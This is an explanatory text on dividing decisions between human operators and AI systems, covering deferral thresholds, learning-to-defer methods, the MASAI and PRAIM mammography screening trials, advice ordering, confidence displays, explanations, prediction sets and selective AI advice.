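The rules for settling disagreements assume that the operator and the AI both judge every case, so they save no labour. A designer who is short of staff can instead have the operator or the AI handle some cases, or some steps of each case, alone. The cases that the AI handles alone get no second check, so the designer has to assign each party the work it does better.

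### From fixed division to deferral

The simplest arrangement is a fixed division by type of task. A plant might let the classifier inspect garden tools and have inspectors examine aircraft parts. Everyone knows who is responsible for what, and the plant can test each half separately. But the rule ignores differences between cases of the same type. Inspectors still spend time on aircraft parts that are plainly sound, and the classifier still judges garden tools on its own when the photograph is badly lit.

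A designer can also divide the steps within a case between the human and the AI. The steps are gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and the degree of automation is how much of this work the machine does. At a low degree, the machine only displays data. At a higher degree, it recommends an action and waits for approval, and at a still higher degree, it acts unless the operator objects.

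Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe several control-room tools that advise operators but do not act. GridOptions, which they call the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a power-transmission operator, presents evidence for and against a range of options and leaves the choice to the person. The Swiss Federal Railways' control system monitors traffic in real time and offers alternative routes. A higher degree of automation saves more work when the machine is right, but when it is wrong, an operator who has not followed the earlier steps has less information to work with.

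Triage and deferral both divide whole cases by a score. Triage scores cases by how likely it is that something is wrong with them, and riskier cases get more human attention. Deferral scores them by how likely the AI's answer is to be right, and low-scoring cases go to a human. For example, triage sends a casting with a gaping crack to an inspector because it is high-risk, but deferral leaves it to the classifier, whose confidence is very high.

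### Choosing how many cases to defer

Deferral needs a confidence score, a threshold and enough inspectors. The classifier gives each casting a probability of being cracked, and its confidence is the probability of the more likely answer, cracked or not cracked. If the confidence is above the threshold, the classifier's answer is final; otherwise, an inspector decides.

The oldest rule for setting the threshold gives each handover a fixed cost. If an error costs 1 and a handover costs c, the AI should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. If an inspection costs a plant a twentieth as much as an error, the threshold would be 95 per cent. The rule works if the classifier's confidence is calibrated and the inspector is equally reliable on every casting, but the second assumption is usually the problem.

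Suppose 10,000 cases arrive in a month. The AI decides 8,000 and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, which makes 80 errors. Operators decide the other 2,000 and get 10 per cent wrong, which makes 200 errors and a total of 280. But the 10 per cent figure probably comes from a test on ordinary cases, and the AI has handed over the difficult ones. If operators get 20 per cent of those wrong, they make 400 errors and the total rises to 480.

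Whether 480 errors is a bad result depends on how the AI would have done on the same 2,000 deferred cases. If it would have got 15 per cent of them wrong, or 300, the AI alone would have made 380 errors in total. Compared with that, deferral removes 100 errors if operators are wrong on 10 per cent of the deferred cases and adds 100 if they are wrong on 20 per cent. Deferral reduces errors only if the operators' error rate on those cases is lower than the AI's, which is 15 per cent in this example.

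The AI's errors are not spread evenly over those 2,000 cases, so the designer should look at them in bands of confidence.

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI wrong | Operators wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 500 | 35% | 25% |
| Low | 500 | 13% | 20% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 6% | 17.5% |
| High | 8,000 | 1% | 7.5% |

These invented figures match the totals above. Operators are wrong on 20 per cent of the first 2,000 cases and on 10 per cent of all 10,000. The next table gives the total errors for different thresholds, using either these rates or the optimistic assumption that operators are wrong on 10 per cent of cases in every band.

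| Cases deferred | Errors if operators are wrong on 10% throughout | Errors if harder cases are harder for operators too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 380 | 380 |
| 500 | 255 | 330 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 365 |
| 2,000 | 280 | 480 |

Under either assumption, 2,000 cases is too many to defer. Even if operators are wrong only 10 per cent of the time, the AI is wrong less often than that on the medium band, so it should keep those cases. Under the more realistic assumption, it should defer only the 500 cases where its confidence is lowest.

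The table also shows how much extra staff help. On the hopeful assumption, the first 500 deferrals prevent 125 errors, or one for every four cases an operator reads. The next 500 prevent 15, or one for every 33. A manager with enough staff for 500 cases loses little by stopping there. A manager with enough staff for 2,000 could use the spare time to check a random sample of the AI's high-confidence answers.

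The steps for choosing a threshold under a staffing limit are as follows.

1. Take past cases with known answers and sort them into bands by the AI's confidence.
2. Have operators judge a sample from each band, under working conditions and without the AI's answer.
3. For each band, subtract the operators' error rate from the AI's. If misses and false alarms differ in harm, weight them by cost first.
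4. Defer the band with the largest difference, then the next largest, until the difference no longer justifies the operators' time or the staff run out.

The staffing limit applies every day, not on average over a month. Suppose 500 cases arrive each day, the threshold defers 5 per cent of them and the operators can handle 25. Deferrals match capacity on average, but if cases vary independently, more than 25 will need an operator on a little under half of all days. The plant would need capacity for about 33 to cope on 19 days in 20. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore limits how many cases each expert receives per batch, such as a day's work. If the work can wait until the day's cases are in, a simpler remedy is to drop the fixed threshold and hand over the 25 most valuable cases each day.

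Decisions in control rooms often can't wait, and an operator who receives a problem at the moment it becomes urgent may have no time to understand it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a design for power grids in which the AI raises an alarm in advance when its confidence in its own actions is low. The alarm threshold has to allow for the time the operator needs to take over.

A threshold can also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past scans from five British screening services, followed by a live run at 12 sites in which the AI did not affect patients' care. The live scans differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed recalibrating. A hospital that kept the old threshold could have sent its radiologists more or fewer scans than it had planned.

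### An unsure AI or a better operator

Deferring to an operator when the AI is unsure is different from deferring when the operator is likely to do better. The difference matters, for example, in a plant that has two kinds of difficult casting and enough inspectors for only one.

| Kind of casting | Cases | AI wrong | Inspector wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairline marks | 500 | 40% | 45% |
| New design, rare in the AI's training data | 500 | 10% | 2% |

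The AI alone makes 250 errors. If it defers the castings it is least sure about, the inspectors receive the ones with hairline marks and the total rises to 275. If the plant instead sends them castings of the new design, the total falls to 210. The AI is fairly confident about the new design, but the inspectors know it better.

Research on learning to defer trains an AI to make this comparison. According to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Madras and colleagues had used the same framework in 2018. It has two parts, a classifier h that answers and a rejector r that decides who should answer. For a case x with true answer y, let m be the expert's answer, and let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. When every error costs the same, the aim is to minimise

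L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Each 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so the formula counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best possible system defers when

P(AI's best answer is right | x) ≤ P(expert is right | x)

The designer can add a penalty for the expert's time to the expert's side of the objective. When staff are short, raising that penalty until the experts can handle all the deferred cases gives the same result as working down the confidence bands.

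A natural way to apply the rule is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the classifier's probability of being right with the expert's. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this finds the best rule if the models are flexible enough and have enough data. With simpler models it can fail, because the classifier is partly fitted to cases that the expert will decide. Their example has two groups of cases. The expert is always right on the larger group, which a simple model can't classify at all, but the model can easily classify the smaller group. A model trained on both groups probably does badly on each. It would be better to train the model only on the smaller group and defer the rest to the expert.

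Their method trains both parts together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training case, the system minimises

−log p(y) − 1{m = y} × log p(defer)

where p(y) is the probability it gives the true answer and p(defer) the probability it gives to deferring. The first term rewards the right answer. The second rewards deferral, but only on cases where the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising this quantity leads to the best rule above. They argue that the loss used by Madras and colleagues lacked that guarantee and did not let the classifier adapt to the expert. An adjustable weight can also push the classifier to concentrate on cases where the expert tends to err.

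A classifier trained this way specializes in the cases it keeps and may be poor at those it hands over, so a plant should not run it alone when the inspectors are on strike.

The method needs records of what experts decided on cases with known answers, but not explanations of why they were right, which is useful when they have information that the AI lacks. But it treats the expert's answer on each case as a draw from a fixed distribution, unaffected by which other cases the expert receives. A radiologist who sees only difficult scans may tire faster, expect disease more often, or lose skill as the easy cases disappear. Mozannar and Sontag's tests could not reveal these effects because their chest X-ray experts were simulated.

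Later work relaxes some of the other assumptions. Some methods handle several experts with different strengths, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) handles experts who vary. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods still learn the rule once, from old records. Its own method learns who is good at which cases as the work proceeds, while keeping each person or model within a long-run workload limit. But a better training method doesn't ensure that the operator's strengths are predictable. When Shi and colleagues tried to route AI-checking tasks by confidence, even the best rules did slightly worse on average than the better party alone.

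### The Swedish trial

Breast-cancer screening provides the largest field test of dividing cases by an AI score. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram (breast X-ray). Because very few of the women screened have cancer, most of this work is confirming that nothing is wrong.

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI-supported group, as described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas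 after first looking at the images without them.

The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist's reading of low- and medium-risk examinations. It did not clear anyone on its own, and a radiologist made every decision to recall a woman for further tests. The second reader in this programme could normally see the first reader's assessment, so the check that the trial removed was not fully independent.

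Lång and colleagues reported the results by risk score for about 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers detected | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The developers had calibrated the scores so that each score would go to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7 per cent scored 10. The drift reduced the work in this trial, but drift in the opposite direction would have required more second readings than the clinic had planned for.

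Radiologists read about 5,000 examinations scoring 1 to 7 for each cancer they found, which is a reason to consider dropping human reading for these scores. But the table counts only detected cancers, so it doesn't show how many the AI and the single reader both missed. Radiologists also had information that the AI lacked. Of the 440 recalls among examinations scoring 1 to 9, 114 were for symptoms that the women reported, such as a lump.

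Cancers missed at screening often appear before the next appointment, and doctors call these interval cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gave the detection results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
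|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI support detected 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent interval 9 to 51) with 44 per cent fewer readings. The small rise in recalls could be due to chance, and the false-positive rate was almost the same in both groups. The trial counted readings rather than hours, but Lång and colleagues estimated that, at 50 examinations an hour, AI support saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time among the first 80,000 women.

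Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. The confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 per cent more because of the labour saved, and the upper end of the interval fell just inside that limit. The result is good evidence that removing the second reading did not cause a large rise in missed cancers, but not that it reduced them.

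The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by the sum of those and interval cancers, which appeared in the following two years. It was 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without. Radiologists with AI detected 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would burden women needlessly. The AI group had 68 cancers in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group. About half of the extra ones were high-grade and none were of the lowest grade, which is somewhat reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

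MASAI also tested several uses of AI together. The AI chose who got a second reader, marked suspicious areas, showed radiologists the risk score and flagged the riskiest 1 per cent, whom they were to recall unless the alarm was obviously false. The trial can't separate the effects of these parts, so a hospital that copied only the triage should not expect to detect 29 per cent more cancers.

### The German study

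The German PRAIM study is larger but gives weaker evidence about cause and effect because it was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists. For each examination, the radiologists chose whether to use software that displayed the AI's results. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used that software.

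Two radiologists read every examination in PRAIM, including the 57 per cent that the AI tagged as normal. The AI also flagged the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. If a radiologist using the software judged one of these clear, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of 2,233 such alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the examinations in the AI group that the AI had tagged as normal.

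After statistical adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the other group had 5.7, an increase of 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results are credible but, unlike MASAI's, they depend heavily on the adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual program for the rest, so the two groups differed in risk from the start. The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan. Before adjustment, detection was 6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000, and recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues ran several checks that supported the adjusted figures, including one that looked for an effect where none should exist and found almost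 none.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, because the study did not directly measure how much work the AI could save. Readings would have fallen by 57 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent compared with the group without AI, while detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher. The 20 cancers that radiologists found in the examinations tagged normal, about one in 7,700, would have been missed. This count again leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The paper has no interval-cancer results, which need two to three years of follow-up.

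### What carries over to other work

Even within breast screening, the main studies divided the work in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also covers ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists on every scan, and AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which AI assisted a single radiologist.

| Study | Human reading the AI replaced | Change in cancers detected |
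|---|---|---|
| MASAI | The second, for risk scores 1–9 | +29% |
| PRAIM | None | +17.6% |
| PRAIM, calculated | All, for examinations tagged normal | +16.7% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One of two, on every scan | +4% |
| AI-STREAM | None | +13.8% |

The review calculates a pooled increase of 13 per cent across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM, but advises against using this figure because the three studies addressed different questions. A hospital should look for the study that removed the same reading the hospital plans to remove.

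MASAI cut the number of readers from two to one for low-risk scans, but most workplaces have only one person per case to begin with. If a plant with one inspector per casting leaves the low-risk castings to its classifier, no human checks them. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tried removing all human review for real patients, and in some fields the law would forbid it. Screening also suits triage unusually well, because cancer is rare, the images follow a standard format and many of the mistakes eventually show up in a cancer registry. If a third of cases had something wrong with them, far fewer could safely skip human review.

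Control rooms differ more from the screening model. Their cases affect one another, since rerouting one train delays the next, and the work arrives in surges. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, an airspace's capacity is limited mainly by how much traffic controllers can monitor. An AI that handed over its difficult cases during a storm would do so when controllers had the least time for them. Planning flights and controllers' assignments up to a week ahead is closer to the screening model, because people have time to review what the AI proposes.

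A plant that wants to stop inspecting its low-risk castings can begin as PRAIM did, by having the classifier tag them while inspectors continue to examine every casting. It will need a large sample. If inspectors find no cracks in 3,000 tagged castings, the true rate of cracked castings could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or higher if the inspectors missed any.

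## Arranging a case that both of them judge

Some cases are too important to leave to the operator or the AI alone. A plant that lets its classifier approve garden tools on its own may still want both the classifier and an inspector to examine every aircraft part. The designer must then decide who judges first and what the AI tells the operator. Both choices affect how readily the operator accepts the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In nearly all the experiments on these choices, the operator made the final decision.

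### Who judges first

The AI can judge first, and the operator then accepts or changes its answer. The operator can judge first, and the AI then reviews the answer and points out disagreements. Or the two can judge separately, and their answers are compared afterwards.

*Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) compares two orders, AI first and human first, for recognising objects in road traffic under time pressure. The data come from an experiment in *Performing Best* (Shyshova, Kamdoum Mayouche and colleagues, 2025). In the AI-first order, the AI marked objects and the participant checked the marks. In the human-first order, the participant judged the scene before the AI analysed it, and any discrepancy prompted the participant to reconsider. The table shows how 3,390 decisions ended under each order.

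| How the decision came about | AI first, right | AI first, wrong | Human first, right | Human first, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant and AI agreed at the start | 2,213 | 295 | 1,666 | 314 |
| Correction by the participant | 496 | 386 | 468 | 199 |
| Correction by the AI | – | – | 169 | 574 |
| Total | 2,709 | 681 | 2,303 | 1,087 |

The error rate was 20 per cent with AI first and 32 per cent with human first. The paper's results for separate time limits are consistent with these rates, at 18 to 22 per cent for AI first and 28 to 32 per cent for human first. But its summary table gives 30.1 per cent for AI first and 19.8 per cent for human first, which appear to be swapped. A designer who read only that table would choose the worse arrangement.

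Participants working without AI were wrong 22 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than under the AI-first arrangement. But that average depends heavily on an odd result at ten seconds, when they were wrong on 38 per cent of decisions, compared with 15 per cent when they had six or eight seconds. At six and eight seconds, they did better alone than under either arrangement with AI.

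The paper ranks AI alone above everything else, with an error rate of 11.3 per cent. That figure is one minus the AI's mean average precision, a score for object detectors that reflects both how many of the reported objects are real and how many of the real objects are reported, so it isn't the share of decisions the AI got wrong. Judging by the counts, the AI did much worse on the participants' task. With AI first, both parties were wrong 295 times and participants rightly corrected the AI 496 times. If the labels mean what they seem to mean, the AI was wrong at least 791 times, or 23 per cent, and the participants improved on its answers.

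Most of the gap between the two orders comes from the AI's corrections in the human-first condition, where 574 led to a wrong decision and only 169 to a right one. Söffker and Shyshova don't explain why so many went wrong. They also leave open whether AI first did better because people were less critical of the AI's marks. In the human-first order, people have to judge and then reconsider, which may be too much when each decision has to be made within seconds. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, so the 12-point difference is a reason to test the order in time-critical work, but not to assume that AI first is better.

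### Answering before seeing the advice

Other experiments support having the operator answer first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an added step that interrupts a quick, habitual judgement and makes the person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

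*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 online participants. Each participant looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. In the comparison designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

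| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by 41 points. Forcing reduced that loss by 19 points but made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants answered about 72 per cent of questions correctly with explanations alone and 67 per cent with forcing. Participants who thought harder therefore rejected more of both the good and the bad advice. At the same rates, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by 2 or 3 points if the AI had been wrong on only a tenth of the questions.

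Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found a similar trade-off among 19 veterinary radiologists. The radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight made provisional diagnoses before seeing it. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, the first group was right more often than the second when the AI was right (96 per cent compared with 94) but less often when it was wrong (62 per cent compared with 66).

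By these figures, answering first would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of cases. In the meal experiment, the break-even point was about a fifth. Both estimates are rough because they depend on small differences, and both treat all errors as equally harmful. Answering first may be worthwhile even with a very accurate AI if its errors include a few dangerous ones that operators can recognise.

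Answering first took the veterinary radiologists little extra time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a modest difference. But those who answered first rated the AI as less useful, and they revised only 5 per cent of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. The AI was more accurate than either group, at 94 per cent compared with 90 and 91, so they probably ignored it in many cases where it was right.

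Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also reported slightly less trust in those designs and less desire to use them, but chance could explain these differences. Across all the designs with AI, participants who liked or trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A satisfaction survey could therefore favour the design in which people catch fewer of the AI's errors.

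Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured the same trait and found that, when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy such thinking gave a fully correct answer 2 per cent of the time without forcing and 11 per cent with it. For the others, the rise from 3 to 6 per cent could have been due to chance.

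Having an answer of one's own also gives little protection when the answer is a number. Researchers measure how far people move towards advice as

weight on advice = (final estimate − own estimate) / (AI's estimate − own estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, participants gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.51. At that weight, an inspector who thinks a crack is 2 millimetres deep would settle on about 3 after seeing an AI estimate of 4. The participants moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own, and they moved further under time pressure.

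Using the AI as a later check worked better in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), where scorers marked arousals, brief interruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. When they used the AI only after scoring a recording themselves, their counts beat the AI's own by a margin about four times as large as when they used it from the start, and they missed fewer arousals overall. For individual arousals, timing alone made no significant difference. Many scorers still preferred to have the AI from the start because they felt faster and more confident.

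No single order fits all the evidence. Having the operator answer before seeing the AI's answer makes most sense when there is time for a second look and the AI either errs often or has worst errors that an operator can catch. This order also records the operator's unaided answer on every case, which the designer needs to count right and wrong overrides.

### Separate judgements and earlier help

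When two separate judgements of a case disagree, a second person can settle the dispute, as in the earlier scheme. A language model can also compare the two judgements, an approach that Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the trial of a customised GPT model described earlier. Some of the 70 doctors saw the model's analysis of each written case before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first.

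Doctors averaged 85 per cent when the model went first and 82 per cent when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the model went first (1.1 to 16). Among doctors who answered first, seeing the model's analysis raised the score on these decisions in 36 per cent of cases and lowered it in 8 per cent. The model alone averaged 87 per cent, so there is no evidence from this trial that either arrangement did better than the model alone.

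An AI can also help before either party has reached a judgement. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, asked airline pilots about AI that would help them choose where to divert a flight. The pilots said they wouldn't trust it blindly, but they didn't want to check every recommendation either. Zhang argues that a finished recommendation gives the operator the extra job of reasoning backwards from an answer they had no part in reaching. The AI can instead supply useful information as the operator works through the decision, and hold any recommendation until near the end. On the casting line, the software could enlarge unusual areas of the surface and retrieve pictures of similar parts before it showed a verdict. The support for this idea comes mostly from qualitative work with pilots, so its effect on error rates is less certain.

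### A label or a level of confidence

The simplest advice is a bare label, such as "cracked". It is quick to read but doesn't show whether the classifier was nearly certain or nearly undecided. The veterinary experiment shows how strongly a label can influence people even when they can see the confidence behind it. The screen showed the AI's confidence in every finding and added a red triangle if it was 60 per cent or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20 per cent of the findings with a confidence of 55 to 59 per cent, but 48 per cent of those between 60 and 65 per cent. The evidence was almost the same on both sides of the threshold, so the triangle probably accounts for most of the increase. Radiologists who answered before seeing the output reported 25 per cent of the lower-confidence findings and 40 per cent of the higher-confidence ones.

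An AI's confidence figures should be calibrated, and they should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. An AI that is right on 66 per cent of cases and reports 66 per cent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the operator can't use those figures to tell which answers to reject.

*Beyond accuracy* (a 2025 paper, not the one by Geirhos and colleagues with the same short title) tested this with 110 participants. In four conditions the AI was right 66 per cent of the time and differed only in how informative its confidence was. Participants were right on about 55 per cent of cases before the advice. Afterwards they were right on 67 per cent with the least informative confidence and 78 per cent with the most informative. In a fifth condition the AI was right only 55 per cent of the time, yet participants again reached 78 per cent. A buyer who compared the AIs by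 accuracy alone would have rejected one of the two most useful ones. Each condition had only 21 to 23 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Real systems may not offer such a clear signal. In the work by Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers only moderately well. Zhang, reviewing earlier experiments, concludes that showing a model's uncertainty has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on it, but that models are often wrong with high confidence. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence only when it was unsure made no significant difference compared with an explanation alone.

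### Why explanations can make wrong advice more acceptable

Some explanations show which parts of the input influenced the AI, for example by colouring the words or pixels that counted most. Others show similar cases from its training data. Both are meant to help the operator spot bad reasoning and reject the answer. But examining each explanation takes effort, and Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom do it. Instead, people form a general view of how good the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can make it seem more competent.

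An explanation can also be accurate and still support a wrong answer. The AI in the meal experiment gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour match for each substitute it suggested. When it had picked the wrong ingredient, those figures described substitutes for something that didn't need replacing. A participant who checked only the figures would have found nothing wrong. The experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed to the errors, because no group received the AI's suggestions without explanations.

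Explanations help most when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice only when checking took less effort than solving the task. A box drawn around a suspected crack meets this condition because the inspector can look at that spot in a second or two, but a chart of the 20 image features that most influenced the classifier does not.

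The difficulty of a case affects whether an explanation helps. In one of Zhang's experiments, 200 participants guessed people's professions from short biographies with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI made participants less likely to accept wrong advice on easy biographies. The benefit shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights tended to increase acceptance of wrong advice. Someone with a good idea of the answer can see that the highlighted words don't support the AI's choice, while someone with no idea may take them as evidence. Operators therefore get the least protection on hard cases, where they most want advice. A designer should test explanations separately on difficult cases, because an average across all cases can hide this effect.

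### Several candidates and prediction sets

The AI can offer several candidate answers and let the operator choose, which could prompt the operator to consider a possibility they would have missed. But in Shi and colleagues' work, raters who chose among three proposed answers corrected fewer of the AI's errors than raters working without help. Candidates from several AI systems carry another risk, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats as a pressure to conform. If three systems suggest the same answer, their agreement looks like independent confirmation even if they share a blind spot.

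A list of fixed length also doesn't show how often it includes the right answer. A prediction set instead varies in length so that it includes the right answer at a chosen rate, called its coverage. The usual method, conformal prediction, works with an existing classifier and doesn't require retraining.

1. Take n past cases with known answers that the classifier did not see in training.
2. For each case, note the probability that the classifier gave to the true answer, and subtract it from 1 to get a score. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
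3. Choose the coverage, for example 90 per cent. Multiply it by n + 1 and round up to get k.
4. Find the k-th smallest score, q. For a new case, include every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose a classifier sorts castings into cracked, scratched, porous and sound, and on nine past castings it gave probabilities of 95, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 45, 30 and 10 per cent to the true answer. For 90 per cent coverage, k is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The ninth smallest score is 0.90, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 10 per cent.

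| New casting | Cracked | Scratched | Porous | Sound | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 4% | 2% | 1% | Cracked |
| B | 48% | 37% | 9% | 6% | Cracked or scratched |
| C | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% | All four |

The set leaves out the true answer only if the classifier gives it a lower probability than it gave the true answer on every one of the nine past castings. If the new casting comes from the same production as the others, each of the ten is equally likely to have the lowest probability, so this happens at most one time in ten. The argument doesn't require the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated. But with only nine past cases, the cut-off would vary greatly from one sample to the next, so a plant should use several hundred.

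The inspector can judge from the length of the set how much attention a casting needs. Casting A needs only a quick check, B needs a test that distinguishes cracks from scratches, and C needs a full examination, although a single label would have been "cracked" for all three.

The guarantee has limits that an operator may not notice. It holds on average over all cases, so the set could include the right answer for 94 per cent of common castings but only 54 per cent of the tenth that are unusual, and still average 90. It no longer holds if a new lamp or supplier changes the castings or their photographs. It applies only to the set, not to the final decision. If the inspector must choose from the set and picks the right answer 85 per cent of the time when the set includes it, the final decision is right in 76.5 per cent of cases (0.90 × 0.85). A classifier whose most likely answer was right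 80 per cent of the time would do better alone. Letting the inspector choose an answer outside the set removes the 90 per cent ceiling, but it also lets the inspector reject a set that contains the right answer.

### Staying silent when unsure

An AI can also give no advice on some cases. This resembles deferral, except that the operator decides every case and the AI's silence only removes its advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) sets out a version in which the operator answers first and the AI objects only when this should reduce the expected loss. The calculation includes the chance that the operator will accept the objection. For a yes-or-no decision in which all errors cost the same, and an operator who accepts right and wrong objections equally often,

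errors prevented per objection = P(operator accepts) × (P(AI is right) − P(operator is right))

If the AI is right in 70 per cent of disputes of a certain kind and the inspector accepts half of its objections, each objection prevents 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2 errors on average. If the AI is right in only 40 per cent, each objection adds 0.1 errors on average, and the AI should not object. The designer can also require each objection to prevent enough errors to justify the inspector's time. The AI would then not object in some disputes where it is only slightly more likely than the inspector to be right.

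When an AI stays silent on some decisions, that may affect how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, ran a preregistered experiment in which participants made a series of personal finance decisions. Some had an AI that advised on every decision, and others had one that advised on only some and told them so. Selective advice made participants who considered themselves expert more likely to accept the advice they got, but tended to make other participants less likely to accept it.

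Wolczynski and colleagues favour the explanation that comparing one's own view with the AI's is tiring, especially for people who are confident in their own view. Less advice means fewer comparisons for them, but people who feel unsure of the task lose help they wanted. With constant advice, the self-rated experts accepted less of it as the session went on, and selective advice reduced this decline.

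Two features of the study's design limit what a plant can learn from it. The AI was silent on randomly chosen cases, which isolates the effect of silence but doesn't test an AI that stays silent when its confidence is low. All of the advice was also appropriate, so accepting more of it could only help. If the AI were sometimes wrong, the same openness could lead self-rated experts to accept more bad advice too.

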